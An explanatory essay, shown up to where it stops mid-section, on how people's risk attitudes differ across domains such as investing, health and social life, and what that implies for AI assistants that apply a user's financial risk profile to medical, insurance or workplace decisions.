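# Domain-specific risk attitudes and what they imply for aligning AI to individual users

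## What a risk profile is and what it means to use one in another domain

A risk profile is a stored description of how a person takes risks. Brokers use such profiles to steer clients towards a conservative, moderate or aggressive portfolio, and developers of AI assistants could use them similarly. An assistant that books flights, moves savings or fills in insurance forms must repeatedly decide how much uncertainty to accept on someone else's behalf. But a person's attitude to risk can vary from one part of life to another. Someone who keeps most of her savings in shares may be cautious about surgery or about contradicting her boss. Using a risk profile in another domain therefore raises the questions of whether it predicts what the person wants there and whether a good prediction would entitle an assistant to act on it.

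Suppose a user, Dana, scores at the 90th percentile on a questionnaire about investing, which means she is willing to take more investment risk than about 90% of respondents. Her AI assistant has this score, and she asks it to choose the deductible on her health insurance, recommend one of two medical treatments, and decide how bluntly to word a complaint to her employer. The deductible is the amount she must pay before the insurer pays anything, so a higher one means a lower premium but a larger bill if she falls ill. One treatment may work very well or fail badly, while the other reliably helps a little. Should her investment score affect any of these decisions?

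Existing products already bring together information about a user from more than one domain. ChatGPT Health lets users connect data from apps, wearables and electronic medical records, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). According to Gulf News' *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also show users their portfolio performance and debts once they link their accounts, and it keeps "financial memories" that users can view and delete. iAfrica notes that people now bring questions about health, money and relationships to a single interface.

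### Risk attitude and risk taking

A person's risk attitude is how strongly uncertainty in the outcomes repels or attracts them. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner out. Both like restaurant A more than twice as much as restaurant B, and both believe they have a 50% chance of getting a table at A and are certain to get one at B. Nate tries A, while Kate goes to B. Because they agree on what the outcomes are worth and how likely they are, the difference in their choices comes from their risk attitudes.

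Risk taking, meaning what a person does or says she would do, is broader than risk attitude. It reflects her risk attitude, but also the benefit she expects and the perceived risk, which is how risky she judges the activity to be, whatever the true odds. Dana's score could come from a liking for uncertainty, or equally from years of reading about markets that has convinced her shares are safe in the long run. A liking for uncertainty might well affect her medical decisions too, but a belief about shares would not.

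Within a single domain, the causes of a person's risk-taking hardly matter. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, point out that predicting her risky choices may require knowing only her current behaviour in that domain, whatever its causes. An assistant that moves to a new domain can't rely on that behaviour alone, because some of its causes may be absent there.

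### One small gamble

Offer someone a choice between a sure 8 euros and a coin toss that pays 20 euros or nothing. The expected value of the toss is its average payoff, with each outcome multiplied by its probability:

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10

A person who cared only about the average would toss the coin, but many people would take the 8. Their certainty equivalent, the sure amount they find just as good as the gamble, measures how much the uncertainty bothers them. A person is risk averse about this toss if her certainty equivalent is below 10, risk neutral if it is 10, and risk seeking if it is above 10.

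Suppose Dana's certainty equivalent is 9. She turns down the sure 8 and tosses the coin, but she is still risk averse, only less so than most people. Someone at a high percentile is not necessarily risk seeking. In a well-known set of lottery experiments by Holt and Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues summarise, only 6 to 15% of participants were risk seeking, depending on the condition, so in some conditions the person at the 90th percentile was risk neutral.

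Economists usually explain the choice of the sure 8 through utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person. Expected utility has the same form as expected value, with utilities in place of money:

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

Suppose a person's utility for a sum is its square root, so that each extra euro adds less utility than the one before. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √20 + 0.5 × √0, or about 2.24. The sure 8 euros have a utility of √8, or about 2.83, so she takes them. Her certainty equivalent, the sure sum with the same utility as the toss, is 5 euros, because √5 is about 2.24.

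As Stefánsson explains in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, this theory can represent different attitudes to risk only by varying the shape of the utility curve. It therefore misses a difference between people that matters for Dana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a coffee lover who cannot tolerate more than one cup, and another who would enjoy several cups equally but hates to give up a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two, so an expected utility theorist has to give both the same flattening curve. But the first drinker's choice reflects only her taste for coffee, and an assistant could learn nothing from it about how to invest for her. The second drinker's dislike of giving up a guaranteed minimum might extend to other choices, and only she is risk averse in the sense that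 separates Kate from Nate.

Storing a risk profile as a utility curve can go wrong even when the curve is used only for decisions about money. Stefánsson reports a result by the economist Rabin about a person who maximises expected utility and would refuse an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100, however rich or poor she was. Such a person must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum. A developer who fitted a curve to Dana's answers about small bets and then applied it to her pension could therefore get absurdly cautious results.

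### Domains, profiles and transfer

A domain is an area of life in which people take risks, such as health, finance, ethics, social relations or recreation. Researchers have not agreed on a list of domains. Weber and colleagues drew five from earlier research to build the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), a questionnaire that scores risk taking separately by domain. They then split finance into investing and gambling. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted 358 measures of risk preference into 14 domains, separating insurance from investment and smoking from general health.

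These boundaries determine what counts as a new domain for Dana's assistant. Her deductible concerns both money and illness, and under the finer division it belongs with neither her investments nor her health. A "health" score might not cover her treatment either, because, as *DOSPERT+M*, a survey of medical risk attitudes in the United States, points out, DOSPERT's health and safety items are limited to preventive behaviour. The complaint most closely matches a questionnaire item, "Disagreeing with an authority figure on a major issue", which is one of the social risks in the revised scale that Blais and Weber published in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (2006).

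A developer can build a risk profile from a user's answers, her past choices, or instructions such as "be careful with my savings". A delegate is an AI agent that makes choices on the user's behalf. It can be a proxy agent, which is built to reproduce the user's risk attitudes, or an off-the-shelf tool. The user picks an off-the-shelf tool from a menu, and the developer has set or narrowly limited its risk attitudes. Transfer means using a profile from one domain to guide choices in another.

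Clatterbuck and colleagues would allow some uses of a risk profile in another domain and forbid others. In their scheme, a user rates her general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the developer puts her in one of five classes, each with matching behaviours. For example, a user who answers 0 or 1 gets to the airport six hours before an international flight, and one who answers 9 or 10 gets there one hour before. The agent then refines its behaviour by learning within each domain, but it does not apply what it learns about her investments to her health. The starting class still assumes that her general answer indicates something about her attitude to risk in specific domains.

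### Level and rank

A financial risk profile could still be useful to a doctor even if almost everyone is more careful with their health than with their money. The example below gives invented risk-taking scores for four people, on a scale from 1 to 7, with two versions of how they might behave about health.

| | Investing | Health, version A | Health, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 6 | 4 | 2 |
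| Eli | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Fay | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gus | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The average falls by two points in both versions. In version A everyone keeps their rank, so Dana is more cautious about health than about money but is still the boldest of the four in both. Every health score can be calculated exactly from the investing scores and the general drop. In version B the correlation between the two columns is zero, so the investing scores don't help predict who is bold about health. A person's level is how much risk she takes in a domain, and her rank is where she stands among other people there. Predicting from one domain to another depends on whether people keep their rank.

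Some figures mix the two. Blais and Weber gave their scale to 359 adults and found that risk taking varied about seven times as much within a person, across the five domains, as it did between people. This ratio does not rule out transfer, because the model behind it made no separate allowance for the average level of each domain. A drop that everybody shares therefore counts as variation within each person. If the two averages in version A were further apart, the ratio would rise while the ranks stayed perfect, so a large ratio is compatible with either version.

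*How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) tests whether employees who bore more risk than their colleagues in one benefit choice also did so in others. It covers just under 13,000 employees of the aluminium producer Alcoa, who chose among options for five kinds of insurance and for investing a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account. Employees who made riskier 401(k) choices also tended to make riskier insurance choices, but only weakly, which bears directly on Dana's deductible. Einav and colleagues acknowledge that because they compared employees by rank, their test would not show whether the whole workforce was far more cautious in one domain than in another.

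A delegate ultimately needs the level, because it has to pick an actual deductible. It can estimate the level from Dana's rank if it knows what people in her position generally choose, but it should not just look up the choice at the 90th percentile. If scores in both domains follow a bell curve, her expected place in the new domain is the 90th percentile only when the scores correlate perfectly. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about the 74th, and with 0.2 about the 60th, which is close to treating her as an average customer.

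### How researchers measure risk taking

Bagaïni and colleagues divide the existing measures into three kinds. In propensity measures, people rate their own willingness to take risks, in general or in a given domain. In frequency measures, they report how often they do risky things, such as how many days they drank alcohol last week. In behavioural measures, they make choices in set tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or playing a computer game where each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. A brokerage record fits none of the three, since it contains real choices made outside any set task.

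Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated. On a scale from 0 to 1, Bagaïni and colleagues put it at 0.61 for propensity measures and only 0.25 for behavioural ones. Convergent validity is how closely different measures of supposedly the same thing agree. Across all the pairs they could compare, the average correlation was 0.17. So although Dana scored at the 90th percentile on one questionnaire, a lottery task could easily have placed her in the middle.

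### What transfer requires

For the investment score to guide any of Dana's three requests, four things have to hold.

1. The score measures something real about her, and not a passing mood or a misread question.
2. It lasts. She may have answered years ago, and Bagaïni and colleagues find that people's earlier and later answers agree less as the gap between them grows.
3. It extends to the new domain, in the sense that people who stand high in investment risk also tend to stand high there.
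4. She has given it authority there.

Some of her requests meet the third condition better than others. The deductible is at least a gamble over money. To weigh the treatments, the assistant would also need to know how much she values a full recovery over a partial one, and it couldn't learn that from her risk attitude, even if it knew that attitude perfectly. With the complaint, nobody knows the odds that a blunt letter will anger her employer. Economists reserve the word "risk" for choices with known probabilities and call the rest "uncertainty", and a person may dislike not knowing the odds without minding a wide spread of outcomes. A questionnaire built on lotteries with stated odds would not have measured that dislike.

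Authority is a separate condition because a correlation cannot establish it. If Dana told her assistant to apply her investment profile to everything, it would have her permission but no evidence that the results would suit her. An assistant that had read ten years of her email could predict precisely how blunt she would be in a letter, but she might still want to write it herself. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) open *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* with a woman who lets an AI agent rebook a flight and answer her landlord, but hesitates when it offers to adjust her blood-pressure medication and negotiate her pay. They surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before and gave each person one imagined task from each of nine areas of life. Respondents were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than those involving physical health, mental health or professional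 matters. Many were content for the agent to do much of the work as long as a person made the final decision.

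## Theory: why one person takes different risks in different domains

Suppose Dana invests boldly but is reluctant to try a medical treatment that may work very well or fail badly. She may think the treatment is riskier than shares, or value extra health differently from extra money. She may mind leaving her health to chance more than her savings. Or she may know markets well but know little about medicine. What a delegate should copy from her investment record depends on which of these explanations is true.

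### Perceived risk and the attitude to it

Financial models treat the preference for an asset as a trade-off between its expected return and its risk, which they equate with variance, a measure of how widely the returns spread around their average. Psychologists replaced variance with perceived risk, since people disagree about how risky the same thing is. Weber and colleagues write the resulting risk-return model as

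preference = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

The weight a is how much the person cares about benefit, the weight b is her attitude to perceived risk, and c is a constant. Perceived risk puts her off if b is negative and attracts her if b is positive.

Let Dana's weights be a = 0.5, b = −0.6 and c = 4. She gives an investment 6 for expected benefit and 3 for risk, and the bold treatment 6 for both:

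investment: 0.5 × 6 − 0.6 × 3 + 4 = 5.2

treatment: 0.5 × 6 − 0.6 × 6 + 4 = 3.4

Her attitude to perceived risk is the same for money and health, even though she seems more willing to take risks with money. She needs 1.2 extra points of benefit to offset each extra point of perceived risk (0.6 ÷ 0.5).

Now let the milder treatment have a benefit of 3 and a risk of 1. Its score is 4.9, so Dana picks it over the bold one. But suppose she has misread a leaflet, and with the right figures would have given the bold treatment only 3 for risk. It would then score 5.2 and win. A delegate that copies her behaviour also copies her mistake. A delegate could avoid this by keeping her weights and using better risk estimates, which would make it worse at predicting her choice but perhaps better at following her attitude to risk. It might then choose a treatment that Dana would refuse on her current view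 of the risks. It could also show her the figures and let her rate the treatment again. Weber and colleagues make a similar point about changing people's behaviour, which is that someone with an unrealistic picture of the risks needs different help from someone who can't bear even small ones.

Dana's rating can differ from a doctor's without being mistaken, though. Blais and Weber attribute differences in perceived risk between domains partly to dread, familiarity and controllability. A doctor can correct Dana's belief about how often the operation fails, but she may still dread it, and she may reasonably count that dread as a reason not to have the operation. No table converts complication rates into points on her scale, so a delegate would have to work out how much of her 6 reflected her beliefs about the odds.

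The formula allows b to differ between domains. A person could enjoy risk when climbing and hate it when investing, in which case b would change sign. Some evidence suggests, however, that b is often stable. Weber and colleagues cite research in which entrepreneurs differed from other managers mainly in being too optimistic about the risks. After researchers allowed for that optimism, entrepreneurs preferred moderately risky tasks, just as other managers did. In an experiment with investors reported in *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (Weber and Milliman, 1997), most participants kept the same preference for perceived risk across two series of decisions, although those decisions were much more alike than decisions about shares and surgery. The questionnaire studies behind DOSPERT also suggest that people take different risks in different domains more because their perception of risk changes than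 because b does.

All of this depends on measuring perceived risk separately from liking. Ganzach, Ellis and colleagues (2008) argue in *On the perception and operationalization of risk perception* that one multiple-item measure of perceived risk measures how attractive an option is. They prefer the plain question "How risky is the situation?" If Dana's risk ratings partly record how much she likes each option, the formula counts her liking twice, and the b that a delegate estimates from her answers is wrong.

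### How quickly each good loses value

Extra dollars and extra years of life need not lose value at the same rate. Suppose Dana's utility for x dollars is x^0.9, which is almost a straight line, and her utility for x more years of life is x^0.5, the square root, which flattens quickly because she cares most about seeing her children grow up. For an even chance of some amount X or nothing, a person with utility x^k has the certainty equivalent

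X × 0.5^(1/k)

An even chance of $100,000 is therefore worth about $46,300 to her, close to its average of $50,000. An even chance of 20 more years is worth only 5 years for certain, half its average of 10. In both cases she maximises expected utility and has no separate attitude to chance itself. If this is the whole explanation, a delegate can learn nothing about her treatment from her money curve and has to find out how she values years.

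A coffee drinker who cannot tolerate a second cup is an extreme case of a good losing value as a person gets more of it. Bradley and Stefánsson (2017) argue in *What is Risk Aversion?* that a theory should distinguish this fall in value from a dislike of risk, even where both lead to the same choice.

Dyer and Sarin proposed in 1982 that a person's attitude to risk may be the same in every domain, if it can be separated from how much they value the goods at stake. For example, each extra dollar might be worth less to someone than the last, and each extra hour worth more, while their underlying risk attitude stays the same. Weber and colleagues report that in two later tests, separating out the value of the goods did not make risk attitudes any more stable across situations.

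Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, have revived the idea within expected utility theory. They treat a person's utility as the result of two steps. A function f for each good gives its value to her when nothing is uncertain. A second function, g, then bends the total of these values according to a single number α, her attitude to "pure risk", which is the same for all goods:

u = g(f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …), where g(z) = (1 − e^(−αz)) / α

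Her overall risk aversion for one good is then

α × f′ − f″/f′

Here f′ is how much one more unit of the good is worth to the person, and f″ is how fast that worth changes. Alaoui and Penta imagine a Formula 1 driver who buys insurance and spreads his investments but takes great risks on the track. He is so rich that each extra dollar is worth about the same to him, so his caution with money must come from α. On the track, each step towards greatness is worth more to him than the last. Suppose α is 0.2 and f′ is 1 for both goods. If f″ is 0 for money, his risk aversion there is 0.2. If f″ is 0.5 for racing, his risk aversion there is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so he seeks risk. A delegate that measured only his attitude to money gambles would wrongly predict that he is cautious on the track. If it also learned how he values racing success when nothing is uncertain, it could combine that with α and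 predict his risk attitudes in both domains.

That procedure would let part of a risk profile carry over from one domain to another, but it is hard to carry out. To isolate α, an analyst needs a second good that keeps a constant value and does not affect how the person feels about money gambles. Alaoui and Penta suggest an artificial one, the share of a large group of anonymous strangers who each receive a token. The single α also follows from their assumptions, and the failed tests of Dyer and Sarin's proposal are a reason not to assume that real people have one.

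### Attitudes to chance itself

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes a pair much like the two coffee drinkers. Alice and Bob both prefer a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting $50, so only he turns down the coin toss because of the risk.

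Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, represents Bob's reason with a risk function r, which turns each probability into a weight. For a gamble that pays x₁ or something better, x₂, with probability p of the better outcome, its value is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

The person starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since she is sure to get at least that, and adds the possible gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of the gain. The function r never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of a gain gets a weight of only 25%, so someone who values money linearly would value the coin toss for $100 at $25.

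With more outcomes, she climbs from worst to best and weights each step by r of the probability of getting at least that far. For a gamble that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼, the calculation with r(p) = p² is

1 + (½)² × (2 − 1) + (¼)² × (4 − 2) = 1.375

Buchak gives each person one risk function, r, which applies to whatever is at stake. If that is right, a delegate that has worked out r from Dana's investments can also use it to choose her medical treatment, as long as it uses her values for the medical outcomes. Any difference between the risks she takes in the two domains must then come from her values or her beliefs about the odds.

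Bradley and Stefánsson disagree with Buchak about what kind of thing a risk attitude is. Buchak holds that r is neither a belief nor a desire but a way of structuring one's aims. They reply that Bob plainly wants to hold $5 rather than a bet worth $5 on average, and that he tries to arrange the world accordingly, which is what people do with desires. In their own theory, chances of goods are themselves things a person can want more or less. Write V for how desirable something is to her. Her risk function for $100 is then

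R(x) = V(a chance x of $100) / V($100 for certain)

Expected utility theory requires R(x) = x, so a 50% chance of a prize is always half as good as the prize itself. Bradley and Stefánsson let R take other shapes and define it separately for each good. They see no reason to expect a person's attitude to chances of money to match her attitude to chances of health. A gambler who cares only about average winnings in the casino may be extremely cautious about his health. On this view, we could learn Dana's attitude to chances of money perfectly from her investment record and still not know her attitude to medical chances.

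Their theory also covers dislike of unknown odds, which Buchak's does not. Suppose a bet pays $10 if a coin lands heads. One coin is fair, and a second has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. Suppose also that someone gives a 50% chance of $10 a desirability of 0.6, on a scale where no chance is 0 and $10 for certain is 1. The bet on the fair coin is then worth 0.6 to her. The bet on the second coin gives her either $10 for certain or no chance of it, so its value is the average of 1 and 0, or 0.5, and she prefers the fair coin. If a sure $5 is worth 0.7 to her, she prefers that to either bet and is also risk averse in the ordinary sense. A delegate wording Dana's complaint would also need to know her attitude to unknown odds.

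### May a rational person vary her attitude to chance?

The dispute is over whether it is rational for someone's attitude to chance itself to change from one good to another. Nobody thinks it irrational to value money and health differently, or to find one danger worse than another. *Pure Risk* (Dillenberger and Lu, 2026) defines a change in attitude to chance by holding the value of the sure outcomes fixed. In its example, a traveller finds a trip to Rome exactly as good as $3,000, New York as good as $2,950 and Barcelona as good as $2,800. He is risk neutral about money, so an even chance of $3,000 or $2,800 is worth $2,900 to him, less than a sure $2,950. Yet he prefers an even chance of Rome or Barcelona to a sure trip to New York, because he doesn't mind uncertainty about which city he will visit.

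Expected utility theory cannot accommodate him. If Rome is as good as $3,000, swapping one for the other inside a gamble must make no difference, and the city lottery must also be worth $2,900. Dillenberger and Lu prove that any theory with this swapping property excludes attitudes to chance that vary by domain. Buchak's theory has the property as well, since outcomes enter it only through their utilities. Their own model gives it up between domains and keeps expected utility inside each one:

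V = Σ P(D) × φ_D⁻¹( Σ q(x) × φ_D(u(x)) )

P(D) is the probability that the outcome falls in domain D, and q(x) is the probability of outcome x given that it does. The function φ_D transforms the utilities in that domain, and the more concave it is, the more cautious the person is there. Its inverse, φ_D⁻¹, converts the result back into the utility of an equally good sure outcome. For the traveller, let $2,800 have a utility of 0 and $3,000 a utility of 1, so that $2,950 has a utility of 0.75. With φ(t) = t for money and φ(t) = t⁴ for cities, the city lottery has a value of (½)^(¼), or about 0.84, so the traveller prefers it to New York.

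One argument against such preferences is that they can lead a person through a series of swaps, each acceptable to him when he makes it, to something worse than he started with. The traveller starts with a sure $2,965. He swaps it for the city lottery, which is worth about $2,968 to him. Once he knows his city, he swaps again for that city's cash equivalent. Together, the two swaps amount to an even chance of $3,000 or $2,800, which he values at only $2,900. If he sees the second swap coming, however, he can treat the lottery as a gamble over money and refuse it at the start. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to making each decision in isolation than to the preferences themselves. A delegate that handles one request at a time might easily decide this way.

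In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt asks why rationality should require a single risk function. He imagines a traffic law that lets drivers depart from the posted speed limit however they like, as long as they always do so in the same way. The law is lenient, but its demand for uniformity needs a justification. He then compares two gambles with the same odds. One could bring a gain or loss about as important as an unexpected $100. The other could bring something wonderful or something like slow death by torture. Buchak's theory requires the same risk function, r, for both. The shape of the utility curve can't explain extra caution about the second gamble, because Armendt states the payoffs in utility. That leaves open whether the extra caution is a mistake.

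Armendt reports that Buchak defends a single risk function by appealing to the axiom that a rational person can compare any two gambles. On this argument, if someone can compare a health gamble with a money gamble, it is hard to explain why she would follow one norm for health and another for money. Armendt answers that a single norm might permit different sensitivity to risk in different domains, and he doubts that comparability alone implies a single function. Bradley and Stefánsson hold that rationality requires only that desires be consistent. Expected utility theory in effect requires that once a person knows whether she won a prize, she should not care what her chance of winning had been. They regard that as a claim about what is worth wanting, which a rational person may reject.

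Even a uniform r may matter less than it seems. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that rational agents, under common assumptions, judge whole courses of action, and that Buchak's theory then recommends roughly what expected utility does. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² values money linearly and is offered a fair coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100. She values the toss at −100 + 0.25 × 250 = −$37.50 and refuses it. A package of a hundred such tosses wins $2,500 on average, with a standard deviation of $1,250, and has a risk-weighted value of about $1,795, so she should accept it. A delegate that applied her r to each toss separately would refuse all hundred.

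The case for letting a person's risk attitudes differ across domains seems stronger than the case for requiring them to be uniform. Suppose an AI delegate finds that Dana is more averse to medical risks than to financial ones, even after accounting for her values and beliefs. It would need a better reason than tidiness to apply the same risk attitude to both.

### Experience, opportunity, stakes and reversibility

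Much of what looks like personality may come from a person's situation. Experience makes an activity seem less risky, and it can also make it safer, as it does for a good skier on a steep slope. Weber and colleagues cite research in which managers sharply distinguished gambling, where they could not influence the odds, from business risks, which they believed skill and information could reduce. If Dana buys volatile shares because she thinks she can manage them, she may be less bold where she has no skill to rely on.

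A person may also have taken few risks in a domain because she has had little opportunity. Someone without savings has taken no investment risks, whatever her attitude to them. The DOSPERT questionnaire partly avoids this problem by having respondents imagine themselves in each situation, since, as Blais and Weber acknowledge, most will not have been in all of them. An assistant that learns from bank records can't correct for this in the same way, so it could mistake poverty for caution.

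Stakes matter within a domain as well as between domains. Rabin's result about small bets, which explains why a curve fitted to them is misleading for pensions, holds only if the person would refuse the small bet across a wide range of wealth. Armendt says he might refuse to risk losing $100 to win $110 now, but would accept if he were $100,000 richer. A person may therefore refuse a bet more because of how much money she has than because of her temperament. Weber and colleagues also note that managers appeared to have different risk attitudes when deciding about their own money and their company's.

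Reversibility is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the payoffs. Dana can sell her shares tomorrow, but she can't undo an operation or unsend a letter. A fairly cautious person may choose a risky portfolio if she can easily get out of it. If so, a delegate should copy the conditions under which Dana takes risks, such as "when she knows the field and can get out", and look for past choices made in similar circumstances, whatever their domain. Her decision to resign from a job might be a better guide to what she would choose about surgery than her whole trading history.

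### Why choices alone often leave the cause open

Buchak's example of Alice and Bob shows how hard it is to infer the cause of a person's risk attitude from their behaviour. Alice has a square-root utility for money and weights outcomes by their probabilities, so r(p) = p. Bob has a linear utility for money and r(p) = p². If Alice is offered a chance p of $100 and otherwise nothing, her expected utility is 10p, so her certainty equivalent is 100p² dollars, the same as Bob's. Their answers will be identical however many such lotteries a developer offers them. But if they both value extra years of life linearly and keep the same weights, Alice will be risk-neutral about gambles over those years and Bob will be risk-averse.

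| Gamble | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $25 | $25 |
| 80% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $64 | $64 |
| Even chance of $100 or $200 | $146 | $125 |
| Even chance of 20 more years or none | 10 years | 5 years |

The two people respond the same way to the first two gambles but need very different medical advice. A third person might name the same prices for the money lotteries because she distrusts whoever runs them, and a fourth because her rent is due tomorrow. Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate the problem with a well-known study in which people valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, a 50% chance at $36 and a 95% chance at $78 (all medians). Those prices determine the rate at which people trade money for chances of money, but not how their desire for money varies with the amount or how their desire for a chance of money varies with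 the probability.

More varied questions help identify why someone takes different risks in different domains. The third gamble in the table distinguishes Alice from Bob because it guarantees a minimum. Questions without any risk, such as how much money someone would give up for better health, show how they value the goods. Their ratings of perceived risk, and their choices after seeing better information, help show whether their beliefs were responsible. Einav and colleagues avoided part of the problem by studying only financial risks, so that differences in how much money employees thought health was worth would not distort the comparison. A delegate that has to choose a treatment can't limit itself to financial risks.

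Dillenberger and Lu offer a test of whether two outcomes belong to the same domain for a particular person. The analyst finds two lotteries over those outcomes and a third, chosen so that the person likes both lotteries equally, then mixes the same chance of the third outcome into each. If she remains indifferent for every such pair of lotteries and every third outcome, the two outcomes belong to the same domain. If the outcomes of her health insurance and her portfolio passed this test, an estimate of her risk aversion from the insurance could be used for the portfolio. The domains may be surprising. For the traveller in their example, mountain holidays and money belong to one domain and city holidays to another.

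The test checks for violations of the independence axiom, the rule that mixing the same thing into two options should not change which one a person prefers. The test may be unreliable because real choices are erratic. In an experiment by Quah and co-authors (2025), most people's departures from independence were small compared with more basic inconsistencies, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, or choosing a gamble that was plainly worse. A delegate could therefore mistake carelessness for a boundary between domains, or miss a real boundary because the choices are so inconsistent.

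## Questionnaires that measure risk taking domain by domain

If Dana's 90th percentile came from the DOSPERT scale, it is based on her answers to a handful of questions about imagined investments. Many other people have answered the same questions, along with similar ones about health, recreation, ethics and social life, so researchers can check whether people who give bold answers about investing also give them in the other domains. The result depends heavily on which questions researchers classify as investing and which as health.

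### Building the scale

Weber and colleagues started with 101 risky activities that young adults in Western countries might encounter. They asked 560 psychology students at Ohio State University, with a median age of 18, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to do each activity and how risky it seemed. For each of five domains, they kept the ten activities whose ratings correlated best with the domain's total. Answers about gambling correlated with one another, as did answers about investing, but the two sets were only weakly correlated. After adding and rewording items, they tested the scale on another 357 students and settled on 40 activities, eight per domain. The financial domain has four activities on investing and four on gambling. Respondents can also rate the benefit they expect from each activity.

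The table paraphrases one activity from each group and gives two figures from the 357 students' likelihood ratings.

| Group | An activity to rate | Internal consistency | Correlation with investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing | Putting 5% of a year's income into a very speculative stock | 0.84 | – |
| Gambling | Staking a day's pay on a sports match | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Health and safety | Riding in the front seat without a belt | 0.77 | 0.04 |
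| Recreation | Flying a small plane oneself | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Ethics | Presenting another person's work as one's own | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Social | Asking the boss for more money | 0.70 | 0.02 |

Internal consistency is high when people who give a high rating to one activity in a group also give high ratings to the others. Researchers measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1, and usually want at least 0.70. In *Assessing a domain-specific risk-taking construct*, Shou and Olney (2020) pooled 104 samples with 30,109 people and found alphas from 0.68 for social activities to 0.80 for recreational ones.

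A high alpha does not mean that people will give the same answers later. When 121 of the first students repeated the ratings after a month, their recreational scores correlated 0.80 with the earlier ones, but their financial scores correlated only 0.44, the lowest of the five. The score that Dana's assistant has stored is a financial one.

The last column of the table is also discouraging for the assistant. If scores follow a bell curve, a person at the 90th percentile for investing can be expected to fall at about the 52nd percentile for health and safety. If Dana's score came from all eight financial items instead, the correlation with health and safety would be 0.29, and her expected percentile would be about the 64th. With the gambling items alone, it would be about the 71st. The same students gave all these answers, so the difference comes entirely from which items the researcher counts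 as financial.

Two of the four activities in the investing score, buying government bonds and buying a conservative stock, are fairly safe. The bonds item fitted the group better than the speculative stock item did. People may therefore score high because they have money to invest and feel at ease with markets, even if they have no liking for uncertainty.

When Blais and Weber revised the scale for adults in general, they replaced the two safe investments with a stake in a new business and cut the scale to 30 items, six per domain, rated from 1 to 7. They also rewrote items that assumed a young respondent. For example, disagreeing with one's father became disagreeing with an authority figure. Among 172 people who answered in English, alphas ranged from 0.71 to 0.86. Among 187 who answered in French, the lowest alpha was 0.57, for the social items. Weber's web page *DOSPERT Scale* now describes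 a newer way of scoring the likelihood ratings, which estimates a general component as well as the separate domains.

### Do risk and benefit ratings explain the differences?

Weber and colleagues had the 121 returning students rate expected benefits as well, to find out why a student would take risks in one domain and not in another. They then fitted the risk-return formula separately for each student in each domain, using ten activities per fit.

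The conclusion that perceptions explain the differences between domains better than attitudes do is partly well supported. Only three of the 578 regressions showed a student who was attracted to perceived risk. Students who said they would do dangerous things mostly either didn't think them very dangerous or expected large benefits. However, about 60% of the regressions showed no detectable effect of perceived risk, which is not surprising with ten data points per regression.

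Nearly everyone disliked perceived risk to some degree, and the direction of this attitude stayed the same across domains. Its strength varied so much that a student's weight on perceived risk in one domain had no significant correlation with the same student's weight in another, though noise may have hidden a real correlation because each weight came from so few ratings. The shared direction does not help a delegate carry Dana's attitude from investments to medicine, because that requires an estimate of how much she dislikes perceived risk compared with other people.

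Blais and Weber instead gave each person a single weight on perceived risk for all five domains, and found that perceived risk accounted for 59% of the variation within persons. Because the model allowed only one weight per person, the result can't show that the weight is the same in every domain. Some of the 59% must also reflect a ranking of domains that most people share. Respondents rated social activities as much less risky than the rest, with an average of 17 on a scale from 6 to 42, compared with 27 or 28 for the other domains. They were also far more willing to do social activities than those in any other domain.

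Expected benefit may matter more than perceived risk. Blais and Weber left out expected benefit for lack of time. *Risks deter but pleasures allure* describes research by Dhami and Mandel in which students forecast whether they would do various risky things in the next year. Perceived benefit predicted their forecasts, but ratings of riskiness did not. If Dana hesitates over a treatment, she may simply expect little benefit from it.

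A weakness of all these regressions is that risk ratings may partly reflect how much people like an activity. Weber and colleagues found that students tended to rate an activity as less risky when they rated it as more beneficial (average correlation −0.46), although in most real settings larger risks come with larger benefits. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether perceived risk affects risk taking or the reverse.

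### What the ratio of seven to one compares

The within-person variation in Blais and Weber's seven-to-one ratio includes domain differences that everybody shares. Their published figures can be used to remove those differences.

Each of the 359 adults had five scores, one per domain, between 6 and 42. The model divided the variance of these 1,795 scores into the variance between people's averages (10.78) and the variance of each person's five scores around their own average (72.80), which was 6.75 times as large.

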